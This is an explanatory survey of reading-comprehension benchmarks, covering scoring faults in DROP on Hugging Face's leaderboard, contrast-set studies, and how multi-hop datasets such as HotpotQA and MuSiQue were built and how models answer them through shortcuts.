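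OpenAI stopped adding models to the page in July 2025. The last DROP scores on the page are for models from April 2025, and OpenAI had already described the test in a footnote as saturated for the newer models, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished them. The newest Anthropic and Google models with a DROP score on the page date from 2024.

DROP still appears in reports on base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports F1 scores of 88.2, 88.6 and 88.7 for three base models. The same models range from 28.3% to 55.2% on a test of factual recall, so they differ greatly in ways that their DROP scores don't reflect. Small models may still have room to improve on DROP, and *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on one such model, includes DROP results.

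### Correct answers scored as wrong

The fourth premise in the argument from score to ability was that the scoring rule credits every right answer and no wrong ones. DROP's scoring rule failed to do this on Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face added DROP to the ranking in late 2023 and found that most models scored below 10 F1. Models that did well on other tests should have done well on DROP too, but only a few did.

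The first fault was in the code that cleaned up answers before comparing them. It was supposed to convert every number to a standard form, so that "10" became "10.0", but it missed numbers followed by a line break. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user described how this affected the model Mistral 7B. Mistral correctly answered "10", then started a new line and began to write another passage in the style of the prompt. The code converted the reference answer to "10.0" but left Mistral's "10" unchanged, so the two didn't match and the correct answer scored zero.

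The second fault was that the code ended each answer at the first full stop. This turned 12.25 into 12, and none of the five models the investigators examined closely got credit for a single decimal answer. Models could also keep writing after a correct whole number until they finished a sentence, and the extra words lowered F1. This hurt the scores of better models more, because they were better at imitating the prompt's format and so went on to write a plausible next passage.

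As a test, Hugging Face cut the saved answers at the first line break and recalculated the scores, which agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks. But this couldn't restore decimals that the code had already cut off. A proper repair would have meant rerunning more than half of the examples, and the update that introduced DROP and two other tests had already taken eight years of GPU time. Someone also had to write new scoring code first, because the existing code closely followed DROP's official version. Hugging Face took DROP off the leaderboard, and its *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* later introduced a second version with new evaluations.

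Some DROP questions contain errors that better code wouldn't fix. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 250 DROP questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. They removed 41 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and corrected the answers to six more, which together make up 19% of the sample. The true figure may be higher, because they didn't inspect questions on which every model agreed with the reference answer. A model can still score points on a flawed question, but with this many of them, a gap of three or four points between two models near the top isn't good evidence that one reads better.

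### Small edits by experts

The scoring faults made models look worse than they were, but other experiments suggest that the earlier, specialized models' scores overstated their ability. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), a team that included several of DROP's makers, edited existing test questions slightly, usually in ways that changed the right answer. A question and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model that relies on a shortcut will often give its old answer to the edited question.

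For DROP, three experts spent about 16 hours writing 947 edited questions in 623 sets. Some edits added a reasoning step, some reversed part of the meaning, such as changing "shortest" to "longest", and some changed the order of events. An edit to the order of events could, for example, swap the two dates in the passage used to ask whether Charles went first to Castile or to Barcelona. A model that always picks the place mentioned first would still answer Castile, which would now be wrong.

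MTMSN's F1 fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited questions. It answered every question correctly (F1 above 0.8) in only 39% of the sets. In a sample of 100 edits, it scored 67.5 on questions with added steps, 53.2 on questions with a reversed meaning and 47.3 on questions with reordered events.

Extra steps lowered scores the least. Reordering two events makes a question no harder for someone who reads the dates, but it removes a pattern that Gardner and colleagues had noticed in DROP, where questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the text. MTMSN had probably learned to use this pattern. The team checked whether people found the edited questions harder on four other datasets, but not on DROP. People lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points on those four, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain a fall of 26 points.

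Al-Negheimish and colleagues found similar weaknesses by withholding or scrambling parts of the input. When they shuffled the words of each question, models still scored between 35 and 61 F1. A person could often work out what a jumbled question was asking, so their results on comparison questions are more troubling. They replaced each passage with an unrelated one and measured the share of its correct answers that each model kept. With two options, guessing would preserve about half. NAQANet kept at least 95%, so it was hardly using the passage on these questions. One of them asks whether a place has more households or more people, which can be answered without the passage. NumNet+ kept less than 28%, so a higher leaderboard score did sometimes come with more use of the passage.

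Evidence on newer models is thinner. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced passages with edited versions from Wikipedia's revision history. Across 13 open models, DROP scores fell by an average of 22%, the largest fall on any of seven datasets. But Wu and colleagues kept a question as long as its reference answer still appeared somewhere in the edited passage. That check makes sense for an answer copied from the text, but not for a count. If the reference answer is 2 and an edit adds a third item to the list, the digit 2 can easily still appear in the passage, and a model that correctly answers 3 is marked wrong. Some of the 22% fall may come from scoring errors of this kind.

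### What the BiDAF filter selected

Dua and colleagues used BiDAF to teach workers to avoid easy questions, which ruled out many that a program could answer by copying the nearest phrase. But because BiDAF could only copy from the passage, questions whose answers weren't there were accepted however simple the calculation. For example, BiDAF cannot answer "How many percent were not German?", though the question is easy for a model that can subtract from 100. MTMSN was right 96.3% of the time when it selected that operation.

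The filter also did little to make the questions varied. Workers who found a type of question that BiDAF always failed had an incentive to write more of them. Gardner and colleagues report that 2 is the most common answer to "How many...?" questions and that many questions need only one step. Dua and colleagues had looked for such patterns by training a model on the questions without the passages, and it scored only 8.6 F1. But that model could answer only with words from the question, so it could not exploit how often the answer is 2.

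The first scores were also low partly because workers could submit only questions that BiDAF got wrong. The early systems copied spans just as BiDAF did, so they were likely to get those questions wrong too. The gap of 64 points between BERT and the experts is therefore a poor measure of how hard the reading was. The filter did not exclude everything that BiDAF could learn, since the same design scored 27.5 F1 on the test questions after training on DROP.

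A stronger adversarial model would catch more easy questions. AdversarialQA, one of the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues tested, has separate sets of questions written against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Gardner and colleagues object to writing questions against a model, because it biases the dataset toward that model's failures. They wrote their contrast sets for DROP without a model, starting from a list of the skills that DROP was supposed to test.

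## Questions that join facts from several documents

Multi-hop benchmarks spread the facts needed to answer a question over several documents, while the facts for a DROP question are usually all in one passage. Typically, the reader has to find one fact to learn what to look for next, and finding each fact is one hop.

### What counts as a hop

The question "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" takes two hops. The reader has to find out that the singer is Thom Yorke, then look up when he was born. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) call Yorke the bridge entity in *HotpotQA*, meaning the person, place or thing that answers one hop and is the subject of the next.

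A multi-hop question can be short. "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" takes two hops, from Lincoln to his mother and from her to her father. A much longer question may describe a person who can be identified from a single sentence. Supplying several documents with a question doesn't make it multi-hop. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, gives several documents with each question, but a few neighboring sentences in one of them usually contain the answer.

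*Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) defines the number of hops as the number of contexts the reader needs, regardless of how many inferences they require. By this definition, a calculation with several steps can count as one hop. Finding the kicker with the most field goals, for example, took four steps, but all of them used the same passage.

Comparison questions are a borderline case. "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" requires two facts, usually from two articles, so benchmarks count it as multi-hop. But it has no bridge entity, and the reader can look up the two birth dates in either order.

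*A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) formally defines a multi-hop question as one where two or more passages together entail the answer. Taken literally, this includes questions that a single passage can answer, because that passage and any other together also entail the answer. The definition also needs to require that no single passage is enough, which benchmark makers have found hard to enforce.

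### Who founded the company that distributed UHF?

MuSiQue contains the question "Who founded the company that distributed the film UHF?" It joins two simpler questions:

1. Which company distributed UHF? Orion Pictures.
2. Who founded Orion Pictures? Mike Medavoy.

Orion Pictures is the bridge entity. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reprints the two supporting paragraphs. The one about the film says its writers struggled to find a company to finance it and eventually got "Orion Pictures' support". The other describes Medavoy as a co-founder of Orion Pictures. Neither paragraph mentions the other's subject.

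The join has two weak points. The reader has to assume that Orion both supported and distributed the film, which are different things. Orion also had five founders, so someone who answers "Arthur Krim" correctly names one of them but doesn't match the reference answer.

A worked solution in *Reasoning Court* (2025) uses one search for each of the two hops. The first is for the film, and the second opens the article on Medavoy because he "might be connected" to the founding of Orion. Someone would have no reason to choose that article unless they already suspected the answer or saw his name in a list of titles. A model that has memorized enough about Orion can answer without either search.

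The number of hops also depends on how writers divide facts into sentences. If Medavoy's article said "He co-founded Orion Pictures, which distributed UHF", the question would take one hop. If the article on the film named only a subsidiary of Orion, and a third article named the subsidiary's parent company, the question would take three. Mavi and colleagues note that researchers also disagree about what unit to count. Two facts in different sentences of one paragraph make two hops if you count sentences, but one if you count paragraphs.

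The number of hops a question takes also depends on what the reader already knows. MuSiQue counts three hops in "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound. Many readers would need only two hops because they would go straight from Belfast to the pound.

### WikiHop: paths through a knowledge base

Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017) introduced WikiHop, the oldest of the four main benchmarks, in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*. They made each query by deleting the last item from a Wikidata triple such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India). They kept a query only if the opening paragraph of the article about its subject didn't contain the answer.

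A program then followed links from that article to others, along paths of up to three articles, looking for anything of the right type to fill the gap, in this case a country. The article on the Hanging Gardens links to Mumbai, whose article mentions India, and to the Arabian Sea, whose article mentions India, Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. If some path reached the right answer, the program put the articles from all the paths into the context, so that paths to wrong answers served as distractors. On average, a model chooses among about 20 candidates after reading 14 short documents.

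This procedure created an unexpected shortcut. When the article on London was in the context, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom, regardless of the question. A program that used only such pairings of articles and answers got 74.6% right. Welbl and colleagues removed the questions with the most frequent pairings. This lowered the program's score to 36.7% and reduced the training set from about 528,000 questions to 44,000.

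The best early model, BiDAF, scored 54.5% after the researchers replaced the names of the candidate answers with placeholders so that it couldn't favor common answers. It scored 81.2% when given only the articles on the path to the right answer. But those articles mention few other candidates, so BiDAF may have found the answer by elimination.

### HotpotQA: people reading linked articles

Wikidata has a fixed list of relations, which limits the questions a program can generate from it. Yang and colleagues wanted more varied questions, so they paid crowd workers to write them. In trials, workers who saw arbitrary sets of paragraphs struggled to think of a question that used them all, so the team paired the opening paragraphs of articles where one linked to the other. The linked article usually describes a good bridge entity, but countries have too many incoming links, and few workers could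 write about technical subjects such as internet protocols. The team therefore hand-picked the categories of pages that could serve as bridges.

For about a quarter of the questions, workers instead compared two entries from the same list, such as two mountains or two bands. Yang and colleagues included yes-or-no comparisons to make it harder to answer from only one article. A reader can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" from the article on Iron Maiden alone, but needs both articles to answer "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?"

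The researchers sorted 100 development and test questions by hand:

| What the question requires | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bridge entity, then a fact about it | 42% | Which team does the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic play for? |
| Comparing two things | 27% | Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? |
| Finding something that meets several conditions | 15% | Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed "The Cobra"? |
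| Inferring a property through a bridge entity | 6% | In which city is a Marine unit based, given the air station it uses? |
| More than two supporting facts | 2% | Which other towns merged into the ward that gave a retail chain its name? |
| Only one paragraph | 6% | |
| No answer in the paragraphs | 2% | |

Workers also marked the sentences they had used, and these are HotpotQA's supporting evidence. A model has to return its own list of sentences along with the answer, and the joint score combines the two:

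- joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision
- joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall
- joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall)

The earlier answer, "Harbor Museum in York", has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. If the model also lists four sentences as evidence, including both of the marked ones, its evidence has the same precision and recall. Answer F1 and evidence F1 are then both 0.67. Joint precision is 0.25 and joint recall is 1, which gives a joint F1 of 0.4, so imprecision in both the answer and the evidence lowers the joint score below either separate score. The first model scored 59.0 F1 on answers and 66.6 on evidence, but only 41.4 jointly. The joint human score was 82.6.

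In HotpotQA's distractor setting, the model is given the two paragraphs that the worker saw and eight more that a search program found using the words of the question. In the full-wiki setting, the model has to search the opening paragraphs of more than five million Wikipedia articles. The first model's F1 on bridge questions fell from 59.1 in the distractor setting to 30.4 in full-wiki, while its F1 on comparison questions fell only from 55.1 to 50.7. A comparison question usually names both subjects, so a search can find both articles at once, whereas a bridge question typically leaves out the name that the model most needs to search for.

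### 2WikiMultiHopQA: templates with recorded paths

A list of marked sentences shows where the facts are, but not how they connect. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) records the connection using triples from Wikidata. One triple gives Summit Entertainment as the distributor of *La La Land*, and another gives Bernd Eichinger as a founder of Summit Entertainment. A template turns these into the question "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?", which has the same structure as the question about *UHF*. The two triples are the official reasoning path, which a model has to produce along with its answer.

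The 192,606 questions are of four types:

- Compositional questions (86,979) chain two relations, as in the *La La Land* example.
- Comparison questions (57,989) set two things side by side.
- Bridge-comparison questions (40,160) do both, as in "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?", and draw on four articles.
- Inference questions (7,478) merge two relations into one, using 28 rules such as "a mother's father is a maternal grandfather". The question about Lincoln's grandfather is an example, and its wording gives no hint that his mother is the bridge.

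On a sample of 100 questions, graduate students averaged 82.3 F1 on answers and 75.6 on triples, while an adapted version of the HotpotQA model scored 58.5 and 16.7. Ho and colleagues suspect that triples are difficult largely because of names, since a person can have several in Wikidata and only one counts as correct.

### MuSiQue: single questions, joined and filtered

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, set out to make every hop necessary. To explain the problem, they suppose that a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others, and so gets all k hops right with probability pᵏ. They also suppose that it can guess the last hop correctly without the earlier answers, with probability r. The intended reasoning is then the better strategy only if r is less than pᵏ. If p is 0.9, for example, the model answers all four hops of a four-hop question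 correctly 66% of the time, so it does better by guessing whenever r is above 0.66.

To keep r low, they built their questions from single-hop ones:

1. **Collect single questions.** The team took questions and their paragraphs from five existing datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD. They dropped likely errors, meaning questions on which none of five trained models produced even one word of the answer.
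2. **Link them.** Two questions can form a pair if the answer to one is a named entity that the other mentions. "Orion Pictures" answers the question about *UHF*'s distributor and appears in the question about the founder. The two paragraphs must differ, and the final answer must not appear in the opening question. Three programs check that both mentions of the name refer to the same thing.
3. **Filter out disconnected pairs.** Models try the opening question without its paragraph, and the team drops it if they mostly succeed. Models then try the closing question with the bridge entity hidden, which here would be "Who founded ___?", given the right paragraph and nine distractors. If they can still find Medavoy, the pair is disconnected and the team drops it. Only 26.5% of closing questions survived.
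4. **Build longer chains.** The surviving pairs combine into questions with two, three or four hops. Some are simple chains. In others, two separate branches meet, as when the reader must identify both a company and a country to find out when the company first opened there.
5. **Separate training from testing.** No single question, intermediate answer or supporting paragraph in the training set appears in the development or test sets.
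6. **Add distractors.** Each context has 20 paragraphs. A search program finds the distractors using the single questions with the intermediate answers removed. It searches only among paragraphs that support other single questions, so the distractors look like evidence.
7. **Write the final wording.** Crowd workers confirm the links and turn each set of single questions into one natural question.
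8. **Make unanswerable twins.** For each question, the team picks one hop at random and builds a second context in which no paragraph contains the answer to that hop. The twin of the *UHF* question might, for example, have no paragraph that mentions Orion. A model gets no credit for either version unless it correctly judges which one it can answer.

The dataset has 24,814 answerable questions, each paired with an unanswerable twin. One of the researchers checked 50 contexts and agreed with the official answerability label on 45. The best model scored 52.3 F1 on the answerable questions alone and 34.8 on the pairs.

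Trivedi and colleagues also measured what some of these steps contributed. A model that could read only one paragraph scored 32.0 F1 on the finished dataset, 59.2 on a version without the filter for disconnected pairs, and 85.1 on a version with an ordinary random split between training and test questions. The random split probably made so much difference because the same single questions then appeared in both sets and models could memorize their answers. A model that never saw the question could identify the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but scored zero with MuSiQue's own distractors.

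One result fits the probability argument. A model that answered the single-hop questions one at a time scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 F1 on questions with two, three and four hops. Another model, which read the whole context and answered directly, scored about 42 on all three. A model that carries out every hop should do worse as hops are added, so the flat score suggests that the direct model was often skipping hops.

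### Sizes and first scores

| Benchmark | Questions | People | Best early model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHop | 51,318 | 74% | 54.5% |
| HotpotQA, ten paragraphs | 112,779 | 91.4 F1 | 59.0 F1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 | 82.3 F1 | 58.5 F1 |
| MuSiQue, answerable questions | 24,814 | 78.0 F1 | 52.3 F1 |

The human scores come from different methods, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest. Trivedi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the same workers 125 questions from each of the last three. The workers scored a little lower on MuSiQue (78.0) than on HotpotQA (84.5) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (83.2). MuSiQue was much harder for the models of the time. With about 20,000 training questions from each benchmark, the best model trailed the workers by 28 points on MuSiQue and by 3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

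Researchers still use all four. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses WikiHop, *KGCaRe* (2026) tests systems on 500 HotpotQA questions, and *ConRAG* (2026) uses both 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains models on MuSiQue's single-hop questions, then tests them on the full questions in the development set without showing how to break those questions into parts.

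### MoreHopQA: an answer that isn't in the text

In HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the answer is nearly always a phrase from the context, apart from yes-or-no questions. If a question asks for a date and the paragraphs contain only one, a model can answer without reasoning. Schnitzler and colleagues addressed this by adding a step to two-hop questions from these benchmarks. One original question asks, "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?", and a model can copy the answer, 27 September 1601, from the context. The new question asks for the date three weeks later, so the model has to calculate the answer, 18 October 1601.

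MoreHopQA adds a step to two-hop questions, using 97 templates its team wrote. Some of these steps involve dates and others spelling, such as giving the last letter of a person's surname. After human checks, the dataset has 1,118 questions. People given only the two supporting paragraphs averaged 84.3% exact match. GPT-4 Turbo got 73.3% on a sample of 150, compared with 88.7% on the original two-hop versions.

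The added step is necessary, but it doesn't make the earlier hops more necessary. If the paragraphs contain only one suitable date, a model can still pick it without identifying the king's father, and then add three weeks. GPT-4 Turbo scored just 82.0% even when it was given the intermediate answer and had to do only the added step, so some of the 15-point drop reflects errors in arithmetic and spelling.

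### How far each method makes a hop necessary

WikiHop's method guarantees a path of articles from the subject to the answer, but the text along the path may not support the fact. Crowd workers who read the paths judged that the fact didn't follow in 25.9% of cases. Where it did follow or was likely, they judged that one document was enough in 44.1% of cases. For example, the path for a query about Witold Cichy's citizenship runs through his birthplace to Poland, but his own article describes him as a "Polish footballer". The program had checked for the word "Poland", so it missed that "Polish" gave the answer away.

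Each HotpotQA question was written by a worker who saw two paragraphs and tried to write a question that needed both. Whether the question does need both depends on the worker's skill and on which distractors the search program added. The question about "The Cobra" was supposed to require checking both the nickname and the team, but a reader who finds the paragraph with the nickname can name Dave Parker without reading about the Pirates. Yang and colleagues estimated that one paragraph was enough for 6% of questions, but other researchers soon found that this was far more common.

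2WikiMultiHopQA's program checked that the article about the subject mentioned the bridge entity but not the answer. A model may still find the answer in the other article without knowing the bridge entity. Ho and colleagues put every question that a single-hop model could answer into the training set, a total of 154,878 questions, or 80% of the data. They drew the test questions from the rest, which made the test harder than the templates alone would have made it. The program also matched names without checking what the sentence meant. For example, it accepted a sentence calling Rakel Dink the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation as evidence that she was married to Hrant Dink. In a sample of 100 questions, 8 had this kind of mismatch.

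MuSiQue is the only one of the four benchmarks that tests at each hop whether a model can answer without the previous hop's answer. Models tend to fail both when a question needs the bridge entity and when the paragraph doesn't answer the question at all, so the test doesn't distinguish the two cases. Schnitzler and colleagues found a question about the husband of the actress Pauline Collins whose supporting paragraph only lists John Alderton next to her in a film's cast. They kept only 34 of 226 MuSiQue candidates, partly because so many had more than one acceptable answer, such as the one about Orion's founders.

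The guarantee also holds only for the models used to test the questions. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filter on the finished development set, with models trained on MuSiQue itself, 21% of the closing questions failed the filter. The original filter used Longformer, a model from about the same time as BERT that can read longer texts, so a model that has memorized more facts or guesses better can skip hops that Longformer needed.

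## Right answers reached without the intended steps

Researchers found in 2019 that models could skip hops in HotpotQA. Some models that could not combine two paragraphs scored almost as well as the best models that could. This casts doubt on an assumption used to infer ability from scores, that a model must take every intended step to answer a question. MuSiQue's makers responded to the 2019 findings by filtering out disconnected questions.

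People often confuse the claim that a dataset permits such a shortcut with the claim that a particular model uses it. One program that can't take the intended steps but still gets the answers right is enough to show that the dataset permits a shortcut. Its success is not evidence of how a different model gets them. Finding that out requires testing the other model itself, for example by changing the text it reads or asking it about the steps.

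### The only county in the text

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives the example "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" The intended steps are to find that Dismore was born in Greenfield, Indiana, and then that Greenfield is in Hancock County. The paper shows a paragraph that describes Greenfield as the seat of Hancock County but doesn't mention Dismore. A language model answered "Hancock County", but when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable.

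The question asks for a county and the paragraph names only one, so the model could answer without finding Dismore's birthplace. If another paragraph described a city in a different county, the model would need to identify the birthplace to choose between the two counties.

The example shows that a shortcut exists, but not whether the model would take it if also given a paragraph about Dismore, because the model could then reach the same answer by following both steps.

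### Models that read one paragraph or sentence at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a version of BERT to read separately each of the ten paragraphs that accompany a HotpotQA question. For each paragraph, the model proposes an answer and estimates the probability that the paragraph contains no answer. Its final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest probability. The model never reads two paragraphs together, so it can't use a name from one to search another. It still scored 67.1 F1, when the best model on the public leaderboard scored 69.8.

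One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was established to protect. The intended steps are to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that the bonobo was formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing which animal the reserve protects. Min and colleagues also cut every question to five words, starting with the question word. The bonobo question would become "What is the former name", and the model still scored 52.1 F1 on the shortened questions.

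They then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account:

| What the question requires | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? |
| One paragraph, because the distractors offer no rival answer | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is enough | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
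| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% | When did a certain album by the band Poison come out? |
| Unclear, because the official answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% | |

One paragraph was enough to answer 69% of these questions, far more than the 6% that Yang and colleagues had estimated for HotpotQA as a whole. About half of those could be answered this way only because the distractors were weak. Comparison questions were a better test of multi-hop reasoning. On those that clearly needed two facts, such as whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the model did little better than chance.

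In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) built two models that score each sentence separately. The models only had to pick a sentence that contained the answer, which is easier than giving the answer itself. The better model succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of WikiHop questions, compared with about 5% and 7% for picking sentences at random. One question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader is supposed to learn first that the company is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence that places the group's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a model can find it directly.

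These percentages probably overstate how many questions a model could answer from one sentence, because a sentence may contain several plausible answers and the model gets credit without having to choose among them.

Chen and Durrett also gave a model only the question and the answer options, without the documents. It got 59.7% on WikiHop, while three published systems that read the documents got between 56.0% and 64.8%. In one question about a person's employer, only one option was an organization. CosmosQA showed a similar weakness when researchers withheld its passages.

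A multiple-choice version of HotpotQA with ten options gave a similar result. The model without documents scored 68.0%, and a version of BiDAF that read them scored 70.0%. The wrong options were names picked at random from the documents, so many were easy to rule out. But the same BiDAF design scored 76.0% when it was trained to find answers in the text and given the options only afterward. The documents did contain useful information, but training on multiple-choice questions had done little to teach the model to use it.

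### Adding a rival match

These experiments show which shortcuts HotpotQA and WikiHop allow. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) tested whether an ordinary HotpotQA model, which read all ten paragraphs together, was using a shortcut.

Jiang and Bansal found that 26 of 50 bridge questions could be answered by matching words in the question to a sentence in the text, without the intended first step. One of their examples asks what the IFFHS, an organization of football statisticians, voted the father of Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The reader should first identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, but a program can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", by looking for a sentence that contains "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992".

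To block it, they generated extra paragraphs by a method they call AddDoc:

1. Copy the paragraph that contains the answer.
2. Change the answer to something similar, such as "World's Best Defender".
3. Replace the paragraph's title, and any mention of the other supporting paragraph's title, with an unrelated title. The copy is now about something else, so its answer doesn't fit the full question.
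4. Put the copy in place of a distractor. Add a real paragraph that mentions the borrowed title too, so that a model can't recognize the fake by a title that appears nowhere else.

The original answer is still correct after the fake paragraphs are added, and the researchers found no contradictions in the 50 examples they checked. But the keywords now match more than one paragraph. With four fake paragraphs for each one that contained the answer, the model's exact match score fell from 42.3 to 26.7. When the model got a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly, its new answer included text from a fake paragraph 96.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the model had been answering many questions by matching words.

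The weakness came partly from the model's training. When Jiang and Bansal included fakes in the training data, the same model scored 37.7 on the altered test. A version that also learned to mark the supporting sentences scored 44.7, almost the same as its 45.1 on the original test. That version may have learned either to follow the steps or to recognize the fakes.

### Asking for each step separately

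Another way to test a model is to ask it about the steps. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split each of 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two sub-questions and had people check the results. One question asks in which year Guns N' Roses performed a song to promote a film that stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The first sub-question asks for the film, *End of Days*, and the second names the film and asks for the year. A model correctly answered the full question with 1999, but said that the film was *True Lies*.

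Tang and colleagues tested three leading HotpotQA models, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA. Of the full questions that each model answered correctly, it failed at least one sub-question in 49.8% to 60.4% of cases. Those figures use exact match, which rejects answers such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013". Under a more lenient rule that accepts close matches, the rates are 38% to 49%. The lenient results break down as follows:

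| Among full questions answered correctly | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sub-questions right | 51% | 62% | 61% |
| Only the bridge sub-question wrong | 23% | 22% | 25% |
| Only the final sub-question wrong | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 5% | 5% |

A model that skips the bridge should fail the bridge sub-question and get the final one right. This pattern appeared in a little under a quarter of cases. Skipping a hop doesn't explain failures on the final sub-question, which has the same answer as the full question and already names the film. Those failures may have occurred because the models were trained on long questions and the sub-questions are short. If so, some failures on the bridge sub-question probably have the same cause.

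The test can also miss shortcuts, because a model that can answer both sub-questions may still take a shortcut when it sees the full question.

### Disconnected reasoning

In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) defined a broader kind of shortcut called disconnected reasoning, or DiRe, in which a model finds each piece of support separately and never uses one to select another. This shortcut doesn't depend on matching keywords. They detect it by checking whether the model can succeed without ever seeing all the pieces together.

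Let *C* be the context and *F* the set of supporting facts in it. Divide *F* into two parts, *F₁* and *F₂*, neither of them empty. The model answers the question twice, once from *C* without *F₁* and once from *C* without *F₂*. A fixed rule then combines the two outputs without any further reasoning:

- For the answer, keep whichever one the model gave with more confidence.
- For the supporting evidence, pool everything the model marked in either run.

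A model meets the DiRe condition if its combined output is correct for at least one way of dividing the supporting facts into two non-empty groups. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide *n* facts, which gives one way for two facts and seven for four.

Trivedi and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. The supporting facts are that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. In a run without the Cold War fact, the model can still answer "India" with high confidence, because only one sentence mentions a country's independence. Suppose that in the other run, without the sentence about India, it gives a wrong answer with low confidence. The rule keeps the more confident answer, "India". If the model also marked the one relevant fact available in each run, the pooled evidence is complete, and the model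 gets full credit even though it never compared the two dates.

To work out how much of a model's score it could get in this way, the researchers take the lower of two scores for each question, the normal score and the score of the combined output. Here is the calculation for the answers to four invented questions:

| Question | F1 with the full context | F1 of the combined answer | Lower of the two |
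|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The model's normal score is 75 F1. It could get 37.5 of those points through disconnected reasoning, and the other 37.5 count as connected. Question D adds no points because the model got it wrong with the full context.

On HotpotQA, XLNet, a model of BERT's generation, scored 71.9 F1 on answers. Disconnected reasoning, in which a model finds facts separately without combining them, could account for 54.4 of those points (76%), but not for the other 17.5. The much simpler model released with HotpotQA scored about as many points that disconnected reasoning could not explain. When the models also had to find the supporting paragraphs, XLNet led the simpler model by 14 points, but disconnected reasoning could explain all but 3 points of that lead. Most of the apparent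 progress on HotpotQA may therefore have come from models getting better at finding facts separately.

The same method can measure the dataset. XLNet reached 59.8 F1 when trained directly on contexts with missing support, which estimates how well a model can score on HotpotQA without the intended steps. The 54.4 figure estimates how much of its normal score an XLNet trained in the usual way could get without those steps.

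However, a model may guess when a fact is missing and still connect the facts when it has both. It may also know from training that the Cold War began in 1947, and so connect the dates properly when given only the sentence about India. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test penalizes such a model unfairly. The 76% is better read as a high estimate of how often XLNet skipped the connection.

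"Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?" added copies of each question with some of the supporting text removed, and gave credit only if the model recognized which copies had insufficient support. This lowered the F1 score available through disconnected reasoning, in which a model uses the supporting facts without connecting them, from 59.8 to 40.7. MuSiQue applies the same idea by pairing questions with unanswerable versions.

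### Shortcuts that people take

Using such cues is arguably not a failure of reading. If a question asks for an animal and only one paragraph describes one, choosing that animal is sensible. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with one of the two supporting paragraphs missing, and the students scored 82.1 F1. Another group, given all ten paragraphs, scored 87.4.

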